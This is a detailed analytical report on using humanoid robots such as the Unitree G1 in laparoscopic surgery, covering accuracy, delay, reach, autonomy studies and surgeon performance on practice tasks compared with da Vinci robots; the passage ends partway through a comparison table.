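Humanoids that assisted in surgery would still compete with dedicated machines. Cho and colleagues list several robotic camera holders that already work at the bedside, and Kernbach and colleagues describe robots that pass instruments. One of these, Quirubot, recognised 27 instruments with an average accuracy above 98% and responded correctly to 94.2% of spoken commands from a set of 82. Wheeled robots already deliver hospital supplies without the risk of falling over. Kernbach and colleagues accept that dedicated machines may be cheaper and safer at first, and that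 a robot does not need legs to be useful in an operating room. They are betting that one humanoid able to do many jobs will eventually be worth more than several specialised machines.

General-purpose robots must improve a lot before that bet succeeds. Kernbach and colleagues cite encouraging results from homes and similar settings, including a robot learning method that raised the success rate for putting objects in the right place from 32% to 71%. That is a large improvement, but it would be dangerous in an operating room if nearly three objects in ten still ended up in the wrong place. Nurses count sponges and instruments before, during and after surgery to make sure nothing is left inside the patient.

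Kernbach and colleagues regard autonomy, more than physical ability, as the main remaining barrier. The pig operations suggest otherwise for surgery, since the G1 lacked reach and strength and sometimes overheated, even with a surgeon controlling it. Kernbach and colleagues are probably right about fetching and cleaning, where teleoperation makes little economic sense. An operation needs a surgeon anyway, so controlling a robot can be a good use of the surgeon's time, whereas steering a robot to the supply cupboard saves a nurse little effort compared with walking there.

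The jobs that are safest for patients are therefore the ones that most need the robot to work by itself. Kernbach and colleagues suggest that one experienced nurse could supervise robots in several rooms and take over when something goes wrong, much as some anaesthetists supervise several operations at once. The saving would depend on how often the robots needed help, which nobody yet knows for humanoids in an operating room.

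### Whether better AI favours a human shape

Yip's argument from AI rests on two separate claims, that surgical data from dedicated robots are too expensive to collect and that skills learned in industry will carry over to surgery. The week his article appeared, the same journal published a Johns Hopkins study that bears on the first claim. In *SRT-H*, Kim, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a robot to carry out one stage of gallbladder removal. It succeeded without human intervention in all eight tests, each on a pig gallbladder outside the body. The robot was a da Vinci Research Kit, according to New Atlas.

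The stage was clipping and cutting, which people did by hand in the San Diego operations. Axel Krieger, one of the engineers, explained in Science Friday's *A Robot Performed Surgery All By Itself* (2025) that the robot had to find the artery and the duct, put three plastic clips on each and cut between the clips. People demonstrated the steps many times, and a neural network learned by imitation to link the camera's picture to the right movement.

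SRT-H uses two networks. The planning network produces an instruction in words that either sets the next task or corrects a mistake, and the second network turns that instruction into robot movements. If the clipper misses the artery, for example, the planning network can issue a correction. To prepare for such cases, the team started some demonstrations with the clipper or cutter deliberately misaligned.

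Krieger told Science Friday that the team had made only a small comparison between the robot and one surgeon. The robot moved more smoothly but more slowly, partly because the team ran it slowly enough that they could step in. New Atlas made a stronger claim, that the robot had removed a gallbladder on its own with the skill of an experienced surgeon. The gallbladders came from dead animals, so there was no breathing or bleeding, and the robot did not do the dissection that surgeons find hard in scarred tissue. It succeeded in all eight attempts, but its true failure rate could still be as high as about 31%, by the usual 95% confidence limit. Krieger said the next step was to operate on live pigs.

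Even so, the result weakens Yip's claim about data. The team gathered its data on about 30 specimens from butchers, a modest number for a stage that requires considerable precision. Yip's claim may still hold for a robot that could perform whole operations on patients with widely varying anatomy, and Krieger himself called getting the right training data the hardest part of the work.

Some sources of training data may cost less than new demonstrations. *SurgVIL* (2026) proposes using open-source surgical videos to train surgical robots on a larger scale. Videos show how an instrument moved but not how hard it pulled, though unlike factory data, they do come from surgery.

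The claim that industrial skills will carry over to surgery is harder to assess. Kernbach and colleagues found no study that had tested, in a clinical setting, skills transferred from one type of robot to another. Industrial robots learn to pick up, carry and place objects, which is much closer to a scrub nurse's work than to peeling scarred fat away from a bile duct. Yip's argument therefore seems to support humanoid assistants better than humanoid surgeons, and the early jobs he suggests are all assistants' jobs. *Imitation Learning for Robot Assistance in Open Surgery* (2026) tested general-purpose learning methods on suture following, in which an assistant manages the loose thread while the surgeon sews, and judged that kind of help feasible.

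Yip hopes skills will also move in the other direction. He told Oitzman he would like to take an autonomous procedure designed for da Vinci and "basically copy and paste it" onto a humanoid. But if skills moved between robots that easily, da Vinci could also use what industrial robots had learned, and a hospital would have less reason to buy a humanoid for its AI.

Yip could reply that a network that chooses the next surgical step might work on any robot, even if the network that controls the movements would need retraining for each body. That is plausible, and it would help humanoids catch up, but the surgical knowledge would still have come from a dedicated machine.

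General-purpose AI does not require a general-purpose body. *General-purpose foundation models for increased autonomy in robot-assisted surgery* (Schmidgall, Kim and colleagues, 2024) proposed using broadly trained models to make surgical robots more autonomous. Krieger was a co-author, and the system his group later built ran on da Vinci hardware.

### Autonomy that supports clinicians

Pierre Dupont, a professor of surgery at Harvard Medical School who builds robots for heart procedures, wants to use robot autonomy to make clinicians better at their work and bring advanced treatment to more hospitals. His argument in Harvard Gazette's *Dr. Robot will see you now?* does not depend on a robot's shape.

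Dupont starts from what robots already do without a person controlling every movement. In joint replacement, a robot can mill a cavity in bone for the implant, because bone keeps its shape and a clinician can plan every cut on a computer model. Soft tissue is much harder to automate. Surgeons know from experience how tissue will stretch when pulled and how hard they can squeeze it without damaging it, and engineers struggle to put that knowledge into equations. Dupont thinks procedures inside blood vessels are a good next step, because the geometry there is simpler.

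Dupont's laboratory works on repairing heart valves through a catheter, a thin tube that reaches the heart through a blood vessel. Clinicians need a lot of practice to master this procedure and stay good at it, so patients tend to get the best care in large city hospitals. His group found that teleoperation made the procedure easier. He hopes that a robot that does parts of the procedure by itself could make it safe in hospitals that see few such patients. To a clinician who performs a procedure ten times a year, the robot would be like an experienced colleague who explains each step and asks for an opinion.

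Dupont's proposal also addresses Yip's problem of access. Yip would first have a distant surgeon operate through a humanoid, while Dupont would build more of the surgeon's skill into a specialised machine and leave a local clinician in charge. Dupont's approach should depend less on the supply of specialists, but it needs more capable software. The robot would have to recognise when it encountered anatomy its training did not cover, and Dupont says researchers are still working out how to make learning systems do this.

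Krieger also wants surgeons to supervise, though his team hopes to progress to a complete autonomous operation, according to The Robot Report. He expects surgical robots to start handling suction or holding tissue in the next few years, much as cars gained braking and parking assistance. A da Vinci that could do those jobs would take over some of the work a humanoid assistant might otherwise do.

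Dupont's account of the market supports both sides. He told Harvard Gazette that an ordinary medical device needs sales of at least $100 million a year to be realistic, and that a robot needs a market of several billion because it costs so much to develop. Successful surgical robots reach a market that large by being used for many procedures. UC San Diego describes specialised systems as able to perform only one function, which is misleading because da Vinci is already fairly versatile within surgery.

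A humanoid could also get round this threshold if factories and warehouses paid for most of its development. A surgical use would then not need a market of billions, and even a fairly rare operation might justify the extra work. This may be the best economic argument for humanoids in surgery, but the extra work might turn out to be most of the cost because, as Dupont notes, developers design medical devices for specific procedures and win approval for them on the same basis.

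### Questions that divide the three views

Five questions decide much of the disagreement, and evidence could in principle settle each of them.

- How accurate does a surgical robot need to be, and can software hold the pivot well enough without a mechanical linkage? Yip needs only sufficient accuracy, whereas the case for dedicated machines assumes that the extra margin protects patients.
- Do surgeons work better through a humanoid than with hand-held instruments? If they do, a humanoid could be worth having in a hospital that can't afford da Vinci, even if da Vinci is better.
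- Can a humanoid really use ordinary instruments in an ordinary operating room? Without that, it loses much of its advantage as a surgeon and as an assistant.
- Would patients do better, and would hospitals save money once they had paid for the staff who run and supervise the robot?
- Can a manufacturer prove that a general-purpose robot is safe for surgery without restricting it so much that it stops being general-purpose?

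## How the humanoid moves a hand-held instrument, and how accurately

The instruments the G1 held have no motors, because their manufacturer, LivsMed, makes them for surgeons' hands. The robot works them from outside the body by moving and bending the handle, and its software calculates which handle movement will put the tip where the surgeon wants it. Liang and colleagues first published a method for this in October 2025, in *LapSurgie*, and the team used nearly the same method on the pigs. The robot's accuracy depends on that calculation and on how closely its arms follow the calculated movement.

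### From the surgeon's hand to the tip

Each hand controller measures the position and angle of the surgeon's hand. Software scales the movement and converts it into a desired pose (position and angle) for the instrument's tip.

The ArtiSential instrument has a grip, a long straight shaft and a pair of jaws. One joint connects the grip to the shaft and another connects the shaft to the jaws. When the user bends the grip relative to the shaft, a linkage inside bends the jaws by twice the angle. The software limits the grip's bend to 45 degrees, to match the mechanism, so the jaws bend up to 90 degrees.

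A custom mount fixes the grip to the robot's hand. The position of the hand sets the direction and depth of the shaft, because the shaft has to run from the handle through the port. The angle between the hand and the shaft sets the bend of the jaws, and turning the hand about the shaft spins the whole instrument. A robot that can place its hand at any position and angle can therefore give the tip all six movements, including the two that a rigid instrument loses by passing through the port.

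The software predicts where the tip is from the handle and the port:

x_tip = x_handle + (l1/l0)(x_pivot − x_handle)

Here x_handle is the position of the joint between grip and shaft, and x_pivot is the position of the port. The distance from the joint to the port is l0, and the full length of the shaft, from the joint to the tip, is l1. The equation gives the tip's position as the point at distance l1 from the joint on the straight line through the port. It assumes that the shaft does not bend.

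To control the robot, the software has to solve the reverse problem of finding the handle pose that will produce the desired tip pose. The solver starts with a possible handle pose, calculates the resulting tip pose, and compares it with the one the surgeon has asked for. It then adjusts the handle pose and repeats, to reduce a score that combines the error in the tip's position, the error in its direction and a penalty for bending the handle past 45 degrees. If the surgeon asks for a pose that the instrument can't reach, the solver produces a compromise, so the tip may stop matching the surgeon's hand near the limits of its movement.

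The software then adds the fixed offset between the handle and the robot's wrist, works out the joint angles that put the wrist there, and sends them to the arm's motors.

A separate mechanism opens and closes the jaws. A surgeon would do this with two fingers in the handle's finger holes. On the robot, a small motor called a servo moves a finger-like piece in those holes. The software converts the surgeon's pinch into an opening angle of 0 to 45 degrees, compared with 0 to 60 degrees in *LapSurgie*. Because the software controls only the angle and not the force, the surgeon has to judge from the picture how hard the jaws are squeezing.

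### Locating the port

The tip equation requires the port's position. The team's printed markers are squares of known size, so software can calculate a marker's distance and tilt from its size and shape in the head camera's picture, and then calculate the port's position relative to the robot's body.

A small error in the port's estimated position becomes a larger error at the tip. Suppose that l0 is 20 cm and l1 is 35 cm, leaving 15 cm of the shaft inside the patient. The ratio l1/l0 is then 1.75, so if the software places the port 2 mm too far to one side, it places the tip 3.5 mm too far to the same side. An equal error in the handle's position would shift the computed tip by only 1.5 mm, in the opposite direction. If the surgeon slides the instrument in another 5 cm, l0 falls to 15 cm, and the 2 mm error at the port now shifts the tip by 4.7 mm. The tip would therefore drift sideways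 by more than a millimetre as the surgeon tried to push it straight in.

Liang and colleagues found the system particularly sensitive to errors in the port's orientation. One likely reason is that a marker sits some distance from the hole. If the hole is 10 cm away and the software misjudges the marker's tilt by one degree, it misplaces the hole by about 1.7 mm. With the lengths above, that error grows to 3 mm at the tip.

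Breathing moves the port, and the software's estimates of the port's position lag behind because the software smooths them. If a breath moved the port 4 mm sideways and the estimate had moved only 2 mm, the estimate would be off by 2 mm, as in the example. Less smoothing would shorten the lag but pass more of the camera's jitter to the instrument.

Drift of the robot's base may be harder to deal with. The robot records the port's position relative to its body, so any shift makes that record wrong until the camera measures the port again. Turning matters more than sliding because its effect grows with distance. If the robot turned half a degree, a port 40 cm away would move about 3.5 mm relative to it. A robot standing on two legs is more likely to sway by that much than an arm bolted to a heavy base.

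An error of this kind may do less harm to the body wall than expected, because the handle's joint is free to bend and the port can guide the shaft to whatever angle lets it pass through the hole. The wrong estimate then mostly puts the tip in the wrong place or at the wrong angle, rather than dragging the shaft sideways. But in a patient, the body wall has to push on the shaft to bend the joint and the jaws. The rigid holes in a practice box can take that load without moving, whereas an abdominal wall gives way, so the shaft may not end up where the software expects. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that their bench and practice tests relied on an externally enforced pivot, and they report no measurements of how far the shafts strayed at the pigs' ports or how hard they pressed there.

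Other engineers have shown that software can hold a pivot well on a different robot. In *An Open-Source Robotics Research Platform for Autonomous Laparoscopic Surgery*, Rodriguez, Mazza and colleagues (2026) attached an instrument rigidly to a UR5e industrial arm. Their controller splits the desired tip movement into a part along the shaft, which becomes sliding, and a part across it, which becomes rotation about the port. It calculates the arm's velocity directly, without trial and correction.

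Rodriguez and colleagues used the arm to grasp and pull on bowel in a model of the abdomen, in animal tissue outside the body and in live pigs. The shaft stayed within 1 mm of the intended pivot throughout, with a typical deviation of 0.079 mm in the live pigs. They calculated these figures from the arm's joint readings and the pivot position they had commanded. This calculation would not reveal a bent shaft or an abdominal wall that had moved, so the result is evidence that the arm followed its instructions closely, but not that the port was exactly where the software placed it.

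Even so, using software to hold the pivot is unlikely to be the only reason for the G1's inaccuracy. Rodriguez and colleagues had a stiff arm with the instrument fixed directly to it, whereas the San Diego team had a light robot and a bending handle. Rodriguez and colleagues accept that a mechanical pivot is inherently safer, but say such mechanisms are bulky and complex and restrict the workspace.

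### The delay

Using a camera running at 120 frames a second, the San Diego team measured a delay of about 156 milliseconds (ms) between a movement of the operator's hand and the matching movement of the robot's. Liang and colleagues cite earlier research that considers a delay below 150 ms desirable for surgical robots. The 6 ms difference is less than the time between camera frames (about 8 ms), so the G1 is roughly at the limit. That is quite good for a humanoid, since they also cite work that found delays of hundreds of milliseconds in other remotely controlled humanoids.

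A faster solver would not reduce the delay much. One cycle of the control software takes about 24 ms, including 11 ms for the solver. The other 130 ms or so must come from elsewhere, presumably the network, the robot's own motor controllers and the arm's response time.

The surgeon experiences a delay longer than 156 ms, because that measurement stops when the robot's hand moves, and the surgeon sees the movement only after the camera and headset have processed the picture. Liang and colleagues call the video low-latency but give no figure for its delay.

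At a tip speed of 20 mm a second, the instrument travels about 3 mm during the 156 ms delay. A surgeon who stops on seeing the tip reach its target will overshoot by at least that much, plus the distance the tip travels during their reaction time. At 5 mm a second, the delay accounts for less than 1 mm, so a surgeon can work more safely by moving more slowly. UC San Diego said the team is working to reduce the delay while it explores operating over longer distances. Doing both will be difficult, because a longer connection adds delay.

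### Lines and circles

To measure accuracy, the team commanded the robot to trace straight lines 100 mm long and circles 80 mm across with the instrument, three times each. A motion-capture system tracked a reflective marker on the instrument's tip.

| Measurement | Result |
|---|---|
| Deviation from the best-fitting straight line | 1.30 ± 0.03 mm |
| Length of the line traced | about 94 mm |
| Deviation from the circle's intended radius of 40 mm | 10.40 ± 1.32 mm |
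| Deviation of the circle from a flat plane | 1.23 ± 0.14 mm |

The deviations are root-mean-square values. For each, the team squared the error at every recorded point, averaged the squares and took the square root, which gives large errors more weight than a plain average would.

Liang and colleagues found the straight line that best fitted the tip's recorded positions and measured how far those positions lay from it. They did not compare the tip's position with its commanded position at each moment, because that would have required aligning the motion-capture system's coordinates with the robot's, and they judged that the alignment would add its own errors.

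This is a reasonable way to measure straightness, but it leaves out most of the ways an instrument can miss. A perfectly straight line 20 mm from the intended one and angled 10 degrees the wrong way would have a deviation of zero. The method also doesn't measure timing or length. The robot covered only about 94 mm of the commanded 100 mm, so at least one end of the line must have been 3 mm or more out of place, over twice the published deviation.

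A misplaced port could cause a shortfall like this. With the lengths used earlier, if the port were 5 mm farther from the handle than the software assumed, the tip would move sideways about 94% as far as intended. Those lengths are only illustrative, so the match with the measured figure is a coincidence, but the example gives a rough idea of how small an error would be enough to cause the shortfall.

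The circle test is stricter than the straight-line test. Liang and colleagues fitted the circle's centre to the data but fixed its radius at 40 mm, so a perfectly round circle of the wrong size would have scored badly. Comparing 1.30 mm with 10.40 mm therefore exaggerates how much worse the robot is at curves. Stretching movement in one direction and shrinking it in another would also turn a circle into an oval but leave a line straight. The robot may have distorted movement this way in both tests, and only the circle test would have shown it.

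The circle result is still poor, with an average error of 10.40 mm, or 26% of the radius, compared with the 6% by which the line fell short. The circle could have been about a quarter too large or too small, or it could have been an oval with a larger error in one direction. A healthy main bile duct is only about 6 mm wide, so a robot with errors this large would be unsafe near one without a surgeon correcting it.

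For comparison, Liang and colleagues cite an accuracy of about 1 mm for clinical robots under calibrated conditions. Their source, *Comparing the accuracy of the da Vinci Xi and da Vinci Si* (Ferguson, Pitt and colleagues, 2020), measured the actual positions of the robots' tips and found that the Xi's average error could be below 1 mm. That measure includes position errors that the fitted line removes from the G1's 1.30 mm figure, so comparing the two figures makes the G1 look closer to da Vinci than it is.

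Dedicated robots have errors too. Cui, Cartucho and colleagues (2022), in *Caveats on the first-generation da Vinci Research Kit*, report that the kit's calculated tip position can be off by up to 1.02 mm. Cables drive the joints, and the main sensors sit beside the motors, so they can't fully detect cable stretch or friction. The shaft can also bend, or shift within the slightly wider tube that guides it. Cui and colleagues consider 1.02 mm too much for keyhole surgery and recommend regular calibration. The G1 has similar bending and play, plus a linkage that its software has to model from the outside.

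### How much of the abdomen the robot can reach

An accurate arm is of little use if it can't reach the tissue. As a benchmark for reach, Liang and colleagues used the workspace of the da Vinci Research Kit, which they modelled as a cone with a rounded end. The cone is 100 degrees wide at the port and extends 20 cm from it. The volume of this shape is

V = (2π/3) r³ (1 − cos α)

where r is the radius and α is half the angle at the port. With r = 20 cm and α = 50 degrees, V is 2.0944 × 8,000 × 0.3572, or about 5,985 cubic cm. This is a generous benchmark. A 60-degree cone of the same depth, at the narrow end of the range that design studies consider sufficient, has a volume of about 2,245 cubic cm.

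The G1 matched the benchmark for some port positions but not others. At a given height, its workspace shrank as the port came closer to its chest, because the arms had to fold up and ran out of room to move. Liang and colleagues conclude that surgeons will need to adapt the standard port positions to the robot. The team used a standard layout in the pig operations, which may help explain why they had to keep moving the robot.

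In September 2026, the group followed up with *Humanoids for Robot-Assisted Surgery* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, 2026), which simulated three operations on a digital model of a man 180 cm tall. They estimated the space each instrument or camera needs, sampled 10,000 tip poses within it, and counted how many the robot could reach without bending a joint too far or colliding with something. They also list the G1's arm length as 0.45 m, which supports the view that the "arm span" in the earlier manuscript was a mislabelled arm length.

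The table shows the range across the ports for each operation. "Simple placement" means lining up the middle of the robot's workspace with the targets. "Optimised" means software chose where the robot stood and the angle at which the instrument attached to its hand. The H1-2 is a larger Unitree humanoid with arms 0.685 m long.

| Operation | Space needed per port (cubic cm) | G1, simple placement | G1, optimised | H1-2, optimised |
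|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gallbladder removal | 392–532 | 70–84% | 88–91% | 90–97% |
| Groin hernia repair | 865–874 | 61–78% | 87–94% | 83–87% |
| Sleeve gastrectomy (removing part of the stomach) | 2,290–3,009 | 36–52% | 68–78% | 71–87% |

Gallbladder removal needs less than a tenth of the benchmark volume at each port, so a robot with a much smaller workspace than da Vinci's could still perform it. Optimising the position also brought a gain, so a calculated position might prevent some of the interruptions that slowed the pig operations.

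In these simulations, the number of joints in a robot's arm mattered more than the arm's length. The H1-2's arms are about 50% longer than the G1's, yet it did only slightly better at gallbladder removal and somewhat worse at hernia repair. Another Unitree robot, the H1, reached less than 6% of the poses for gallbladder removal because each of its arms has only four joints. Longer arms may still make it easier to reach across a patient or around an assistant.

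Zhang and colleagues call their percentages an optimistic upper bound. They simulated two robots for each operation but did not check whether the robots would hit each other. They modelled instruments whose wrists have their own powered joints. The hand-held instruments bend only when the robot bends its hand relative to the shaft, which uses up some of the arm's freedom of movement, so the G1's real reach with them is probably lower. The simulation tested only geometry, so an arm that could reach a pose might still be too weak to pull on tissue there.

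Even 90% leaves one pose in ten out of reach. The surgeon may never need the missing poses if they lie at the edge of the space. But if they include the best angle for dissecting beside the cystic duct, the team will have to stop and move the robot.

### The dispute over precision

The team did not run the same bench test on a da Vinci, so its measurements can't directly refute Liu's "just as precise" statement to UC San Diego. But they provide no evidence that the two robots are equally precise, and they fit better with the less flattering view Yip gave Oitzman.

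More charitably, Liu may have been talking about the whole operation, including the surgeon. In *LapSurgie*, Liang and colleagues had already described the humanoid's accuracy when people operated it as comparable to that of the da Vinci Research Kit, based on the errors users made in a practice task. But they also reported that reduced precision and delay were among the main gaps between the two robots. People can make few mistakes with an imprecise robot if they go slowly enough, and users of the humanoid took longer.

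They can do this because they watch the tip and correct its position, which was not possible in the bench test. If the software places the tip 3.5 mm too far to the left, a surgeon at the console does not know the commanded coordinates, but sees a gap between the jaws and the tissue and moves their hand until it closes. The surgeon corrects a constant error this way without noticing it. If the robot turns a 10 mm command into a 9.4 mm movement, the surgeon moves a little farther.

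Ferguson and colleagues make the same distinction for dedicated robots. In teleoperation, the tip must faithfully reproduce small hand movements, but the robot does not need an exact measurement of the tip's position. Chrysilla and Eusman (2019), in *A Compliance Model to Improve Accuracy of dVRK*, likewise consider positioning accuracy "not crucial for conventional teleoperation". The line and circle tests are therefore too harsh in one respect, because they count slow, steady errors that a surgeon would correct.

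But the circle suggests that the G1 may not reproduce relative movements faithfully either. If the robot stretches movement in one direction and shrinks it in another, the tip moves at a slightly different angle from the surgeon's hand. The surgeon can learn to correct for this, though it takes some attention, and will have to learn again if the distortion changes after a recalibration or as the instrument slides in.

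A moving camera could cause a similar problem. Rodriguez and colleagues mounted the camera on a second arm, so their software can track which way the camera points and keep the directions of the hand and the picture aligned. In the pig operations, an assistant held the camera most of the time, and Liang and colleagues do not describe an equivalent correction. If the assistant twisted the camera, a movement to the right at the console might not have appeared as one on the screen.

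Some errors happen too quickly for the surgeon to correct. If the software's estimate of the port jumps, the tip may move before the surgeon sees anything, and the delay further postpones any correction. Other errors happen outside the camera's view. The camera shows the jaws but not the port, where the shaft may be pressing on the body wall, and it may not show part of the shaft resting against the liver.

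Accuracy would matter much more if software took over from the surgeon. Ferguson and colleagues note that automation and image guidance both require accurate information about where the robot's tip is. Chrysilla and Eusman give another example, virtual fixtures, which are software barriers that could, for instance, keep an instrument away from the main bile duct. A barrier several millimetres out of place would be of little use. An autonomous robot could instead use the camera to track the tip and correct its position, as a surgeon does, but it would then have to recognise the instrument through blood and smoke. Yip hopes to copy autonomous procedures from da Vinci to a humanoid, which would require either accurate information about the tip's position or this kind of visual correction.

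### What better calibration could cure

Liang and colleagues attribute the problem mainly to measuring the instrument by hand and to errors in locating the port. If they are right, much of it can be fixed. LivsMed does not publish the instrument's dimensions, but a manufacturer's drawing would supply them. The team might also be able to estimate them with the motion-capture system it already has, by adjusting the assumed lengths until the predicted path matches the recorded one.

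The line's deviation varied by only 0.03 mm across three attempts, and the circle's by 1.32 mm around an average of 10.40 mm. This small spread is some evidence that the error comes from a repeatable cause, such as a wrong length in the software, which engineers can correct. Random slipping and shaking would probably have caused more variation. But three runs are very few, and two circles can have equal average errors while being wrong in different places.

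It is also unclear whether measuring an instrument wrongly by a few millimetres could distort a circle by a quarter of its radius. Flexing arms, play in the handle's linkage or joints working close to their limits could all contribute. Liang and colleagues did not test these causes separately, so their explanation is plausible but unproven.

Calibration works less well for a port that moves, because the robot has to keep tracking it throughout the operation. The da Vinci Si, an older dedicated robot, had a related weakness. Ferguson and colleagues found that it was accurate only if nobody moved the joints that position its arms before surgery, while the newer Xi stayed accurate either way. Intuitive, which makes the da Vinci, could redesign its own machine, but a team using a ready-made humanoid can add better cameras or clamp the robot to the floor, and clamping it would reduce its mobility.

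The remaining faults are in the robot's body. Calibration cannot strengthen the G1's motors or stiffen its arm, and standing in a better position can recover only some of its missing reach. Most of the delay also seems to come from outside the team's solver, possibly from hardware that only Unitree can change. In *LapSurgie*, Liang and colleagues expected better hardware, more efficient control and more accurate geometric modelling to resolve both the delay and the loss of precision. Nine months later, the team was still measuring the instruments by hand. Repeating the circle test with an instrument of known dimensions, first with the robot standing freely and then with its body clamped, would show how much of the 10.40 mm is due to calibration.

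## How surgeons performed on practice tasks

A surgeon who can see the instrument's tip can correct much of the G1's inaccuracy, so bench measurements are only a rough guide to how well people perform with the robot. Liang and colleagues also had people do two dry-lab exercises, which surgeons normally practise on a board inside a box. Participants did each exercise with the humanoid, a da Vinci robot and hand-held instruments. In both exercises, they made fewer errors with the humanoid than with hand-held instruments. They made about as many errors with the humanoid as with the da Vinci in one exercise, and far more in the other.

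### The two exercises

The ring transfer task uses four pegs at the corners of a 40 mm square. The participant lifts a rubber ring off a peg with one instrument, passes it to the other instrument and places it on the opposite peg, then does the same with a second ring. Twelve novices with no medical training and six surgeons took part. The dedicated robot was the da Vinci Research Kit (dVRK).

The group first published a smaller study in October 2025, with 12 novices and two surgeons. The novices' averages are identical in both papers, so the newer one probably adds surgeons to the old data instead of repeating the experiment.

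Peg transfer comes from the Fundamentals of Laparoscopic Surgery, an exam that general surgeons in the United States must pass to be certified. The participant moves six small objects across a board, passing each from one instrument to the other on the way, then moves them back. Eight junior and five senior surgeons took part. The dedicated robot was a da Vinci Xi, a commercial model.

Participants had about five minutes to get used to each platform and used the three in random order. The random order prevents tiredness, or practice gained during the session, from consistently favouring one platform, but it can't cancel out experience from before the study. When participants worked by hand, Liang and colleagues gave them wristed instruments like the ones the robot held. The practice boxes held the pivots in place.

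The exercises used different scoring. In ring transfer, each mistake cost penalty points:

- 2 for failing to pick up a ring, or for stretching one on a peg
- 3 for a collision, or for displacing one of the straws that propped up the rings
- 4 for stretching a ring while passing it across
- 5 for dropping a ring away from the pegs

In peg transfer, the team simply counted drops, collisions and failed pick-ups.

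### Ring transfer

| | Humanoid | dVRK | By hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted error, all 18 people | 4.53 | 4.59 | 7.03 |
| Novices | 5.49 | 5.00 | 7.91 |
| Surgeons | 2.61 | 3.77 | 5.26 |
| Time in seconds, all 18 people | 74.7 | 43.0 | 64.2 |
| Novices | 89.2 | 45.4 | 75.4 |
| Surgeons | 45.5 | 38.3 | 41.8 |

The two robots tied on errors, but people took 74% longer with the humanoid. Every novice was slower on it than on the dVRK. Liang and colleagues don't list individual times, but their p-value for this comparison, 0.00049, is the lowest possible for their test with 12 people and occurs only when all 12 differ in the same direction.

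The tie on errors depends heavily on the penalty for collisions. On average, participants had 7.4 collisions with the dVRK and 3.3 with the humanoid, perhaps because they moved more slowly with the humanoid. But with the humanoid they more often failed to pick up a ring (5.4 times against 3.2), dropped one (1.1 against 0.3) or stretched one on the pegs (2.4 against 0.8). Excluding collisions, the humanoid's penalties total about twice the dVRK's. If a collision had counted for one point instead of three, the humanoid would have scored at least 30% worse than the dVRK.

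No set of weights is obviously right. An instrument that bumps into the liver may cause bleeding or do no harm. Stretching a ring is at least a crude measure of pulling too hard, which can tear tissue. By that measure, the humanoid was clearly worse than the dVRK and clearly better than the hand-held instruments.

The robots may differ in accuracy even though they tied under the published weights. The difference of 0.06 points could easily be chance (p = 0.92), but chance could also have hidden a larger difference. The published statistics imply a 95% confidence interval from about 1.3 points in the humanoid's favour to 1.2 points in the dVRK's, so the humanoid could be a quarter better than the dVRK or a quarter worse. If the robots are equally accurate and people vary as much as these 18 did, a study would need about 40 participants to have a good chance of ruling out a difference of a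 quarter, and more than 250 to rule out a difference of a tenth.

The surgeons made their fewest errors on the humanoid, which Liang and colleagues take as a sign that it supports precise work in skilled hands. They may be right, but only six surgeons took part. The paper's effect size implies an interval from about 2.5 points in the humanoid's favour to 0.2 points in the dVRK's, which just includes no difference.

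The humanoid's advantage over hand-held instruments is better supported. Error scores for the whole group were 2.5 points lower with the humanoid, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.014), though it was not significant among the novices alone. Participants were about ten seconds slower with the humanoid than by hand, but that difference could be due to chance.

### Peg transfer

| | Humanoid | da Vinci Xi | By hand |
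|---|---|---|---|
| Time in seconds, everyone | 560 | 118 | 878 |
| Junior surgeons | 765 | 147 | 1,234 |
| Senior surgeons | 273 | 78 | 450 |
| Errors, everyone | 6.25 | 1.33 | 17.45 |
| Junior surgeons | 8.71 | 1.57 | 24.83 |
| Senior surgeons | 2.80 | 1.00 | 8.60 |

Surgeons took almost five times as long on the practice tasks with the humanoid as with the dedicated robot, the Xi, and made almost five times as many errors. The p-values imply that all 11 people in the comparison were faster on the Xi.

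The participants also did better with the humanoid than with the hand-held instruments. All 11 made fewer errors with it, and they were about 290 seconds faster on average. The 95% interval for this difference runs from under a minute to almost nine minutes, because a few people were extremely slow. Among the five senior surgeons alone, average time, errors and overall score were all better with the humanoid, but none of these differences was statistically significant.

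Thirteen surgeons took part, but the averages are consistent with each other only if they cover 12 surgeons on each robot and 11 working by hand. Liang and colleagues mention "valid trials" without explaining what made the others invalid. If the missing surgeons gave up on the hand-held instruments because the exercise was too hard, the true gap between using the humanoid and working by hand was larger than the published one.

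### The rescaled score

Examiners normally stop peg transfer after 300 seconds. The usual score, as *Transference of skills in robotic vs. laparoscopic simulation* gives it, is 300 minus the time in seconds, minus 10 for each object that the person drops out of view or fails to transfer. Many of the San Diego surgeons took longer than 300 seconds, which would have made their scores negative. Liang and colleagues therefore devised a "balanced" score from 0 to 100:

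S = 100 × (1 − (t′ + e′)/2)

Here t′ is the person's time, scaled so that the fastest attempt in the study is 0 and the slowest is 1, and e′ is their error count, scaled the same way. The paper defines e′ using only drops, but the published scores are consistent with counting all errors.

On this scale, the humanoid averaged 85.4, the Xi 97.7 and the hand-held instruments 70.5. The senior surgeons averaged 93.6 on the humanoid and 98.7 on the Xi, but they took three and a half times as long on the humanoid. Under the usual formula, their average times would earn them 27 points on the humanoid and 222 on the Xi, before any deductions for errors.

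The scores are close together because the slowest attempt stretches the scale. Based on the averages, the times must have spanned about 2,600 seconds and the errors about 63, so someone spent around 45 minutes on a five-minute exercise. An extra minute therefore lowers the score by just over one point. Removing the slowest person would also change everyone else's score. The scores are a reasonable way to rank the three platforms within this study, but a humanoid score of 85 doesn't mean that the robot reached 85% of a fixed standard.

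### How hard the work felt

The five senior surgeons also rated their workload on each platform, apparently out of 10.

| | Humanoid | da Vinci Xi | By hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mental demand | 5.4 | 2.0 | 8.8 |
| Physical demand | 4.4 | 1.6 | 8.2 |
| Time pressure | 4.0 | 1.6 | 7.4 |
| Effort | 5.6 | 2.2 | 8.8 |
| Frustration | 4.2 | 1.4 | 8.6 |
| Own performance (higher is better) | 6.0 | 9.2 | 3.4 |

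The humanoid's ratings are roughly halfway on almost every line. The five raters knew which platform they were rating, but their opinions match the times and error counts. In the questionnaires for both exercises, participants complained that the humanoid responded late, had a less intuitive interface than da Vinci and could not reach far enough.

### A research kit and a commercial robot

Liang and colleagues think the humanoid fell further behind in peg transfer mainly because the Xi is a mature product and the dVRK is a research platform. The completion times support this explanation. A ring-transfer attempt involves moving two rings, and peg transfer involves twelve moves, so the two tasks can be compared by time per object.

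| Seconds per object | Humanoid | Dedicated robot |
|---|---|---|
| Ring transfer, surgeons | 22.8 | 19.1 (dVRK) |
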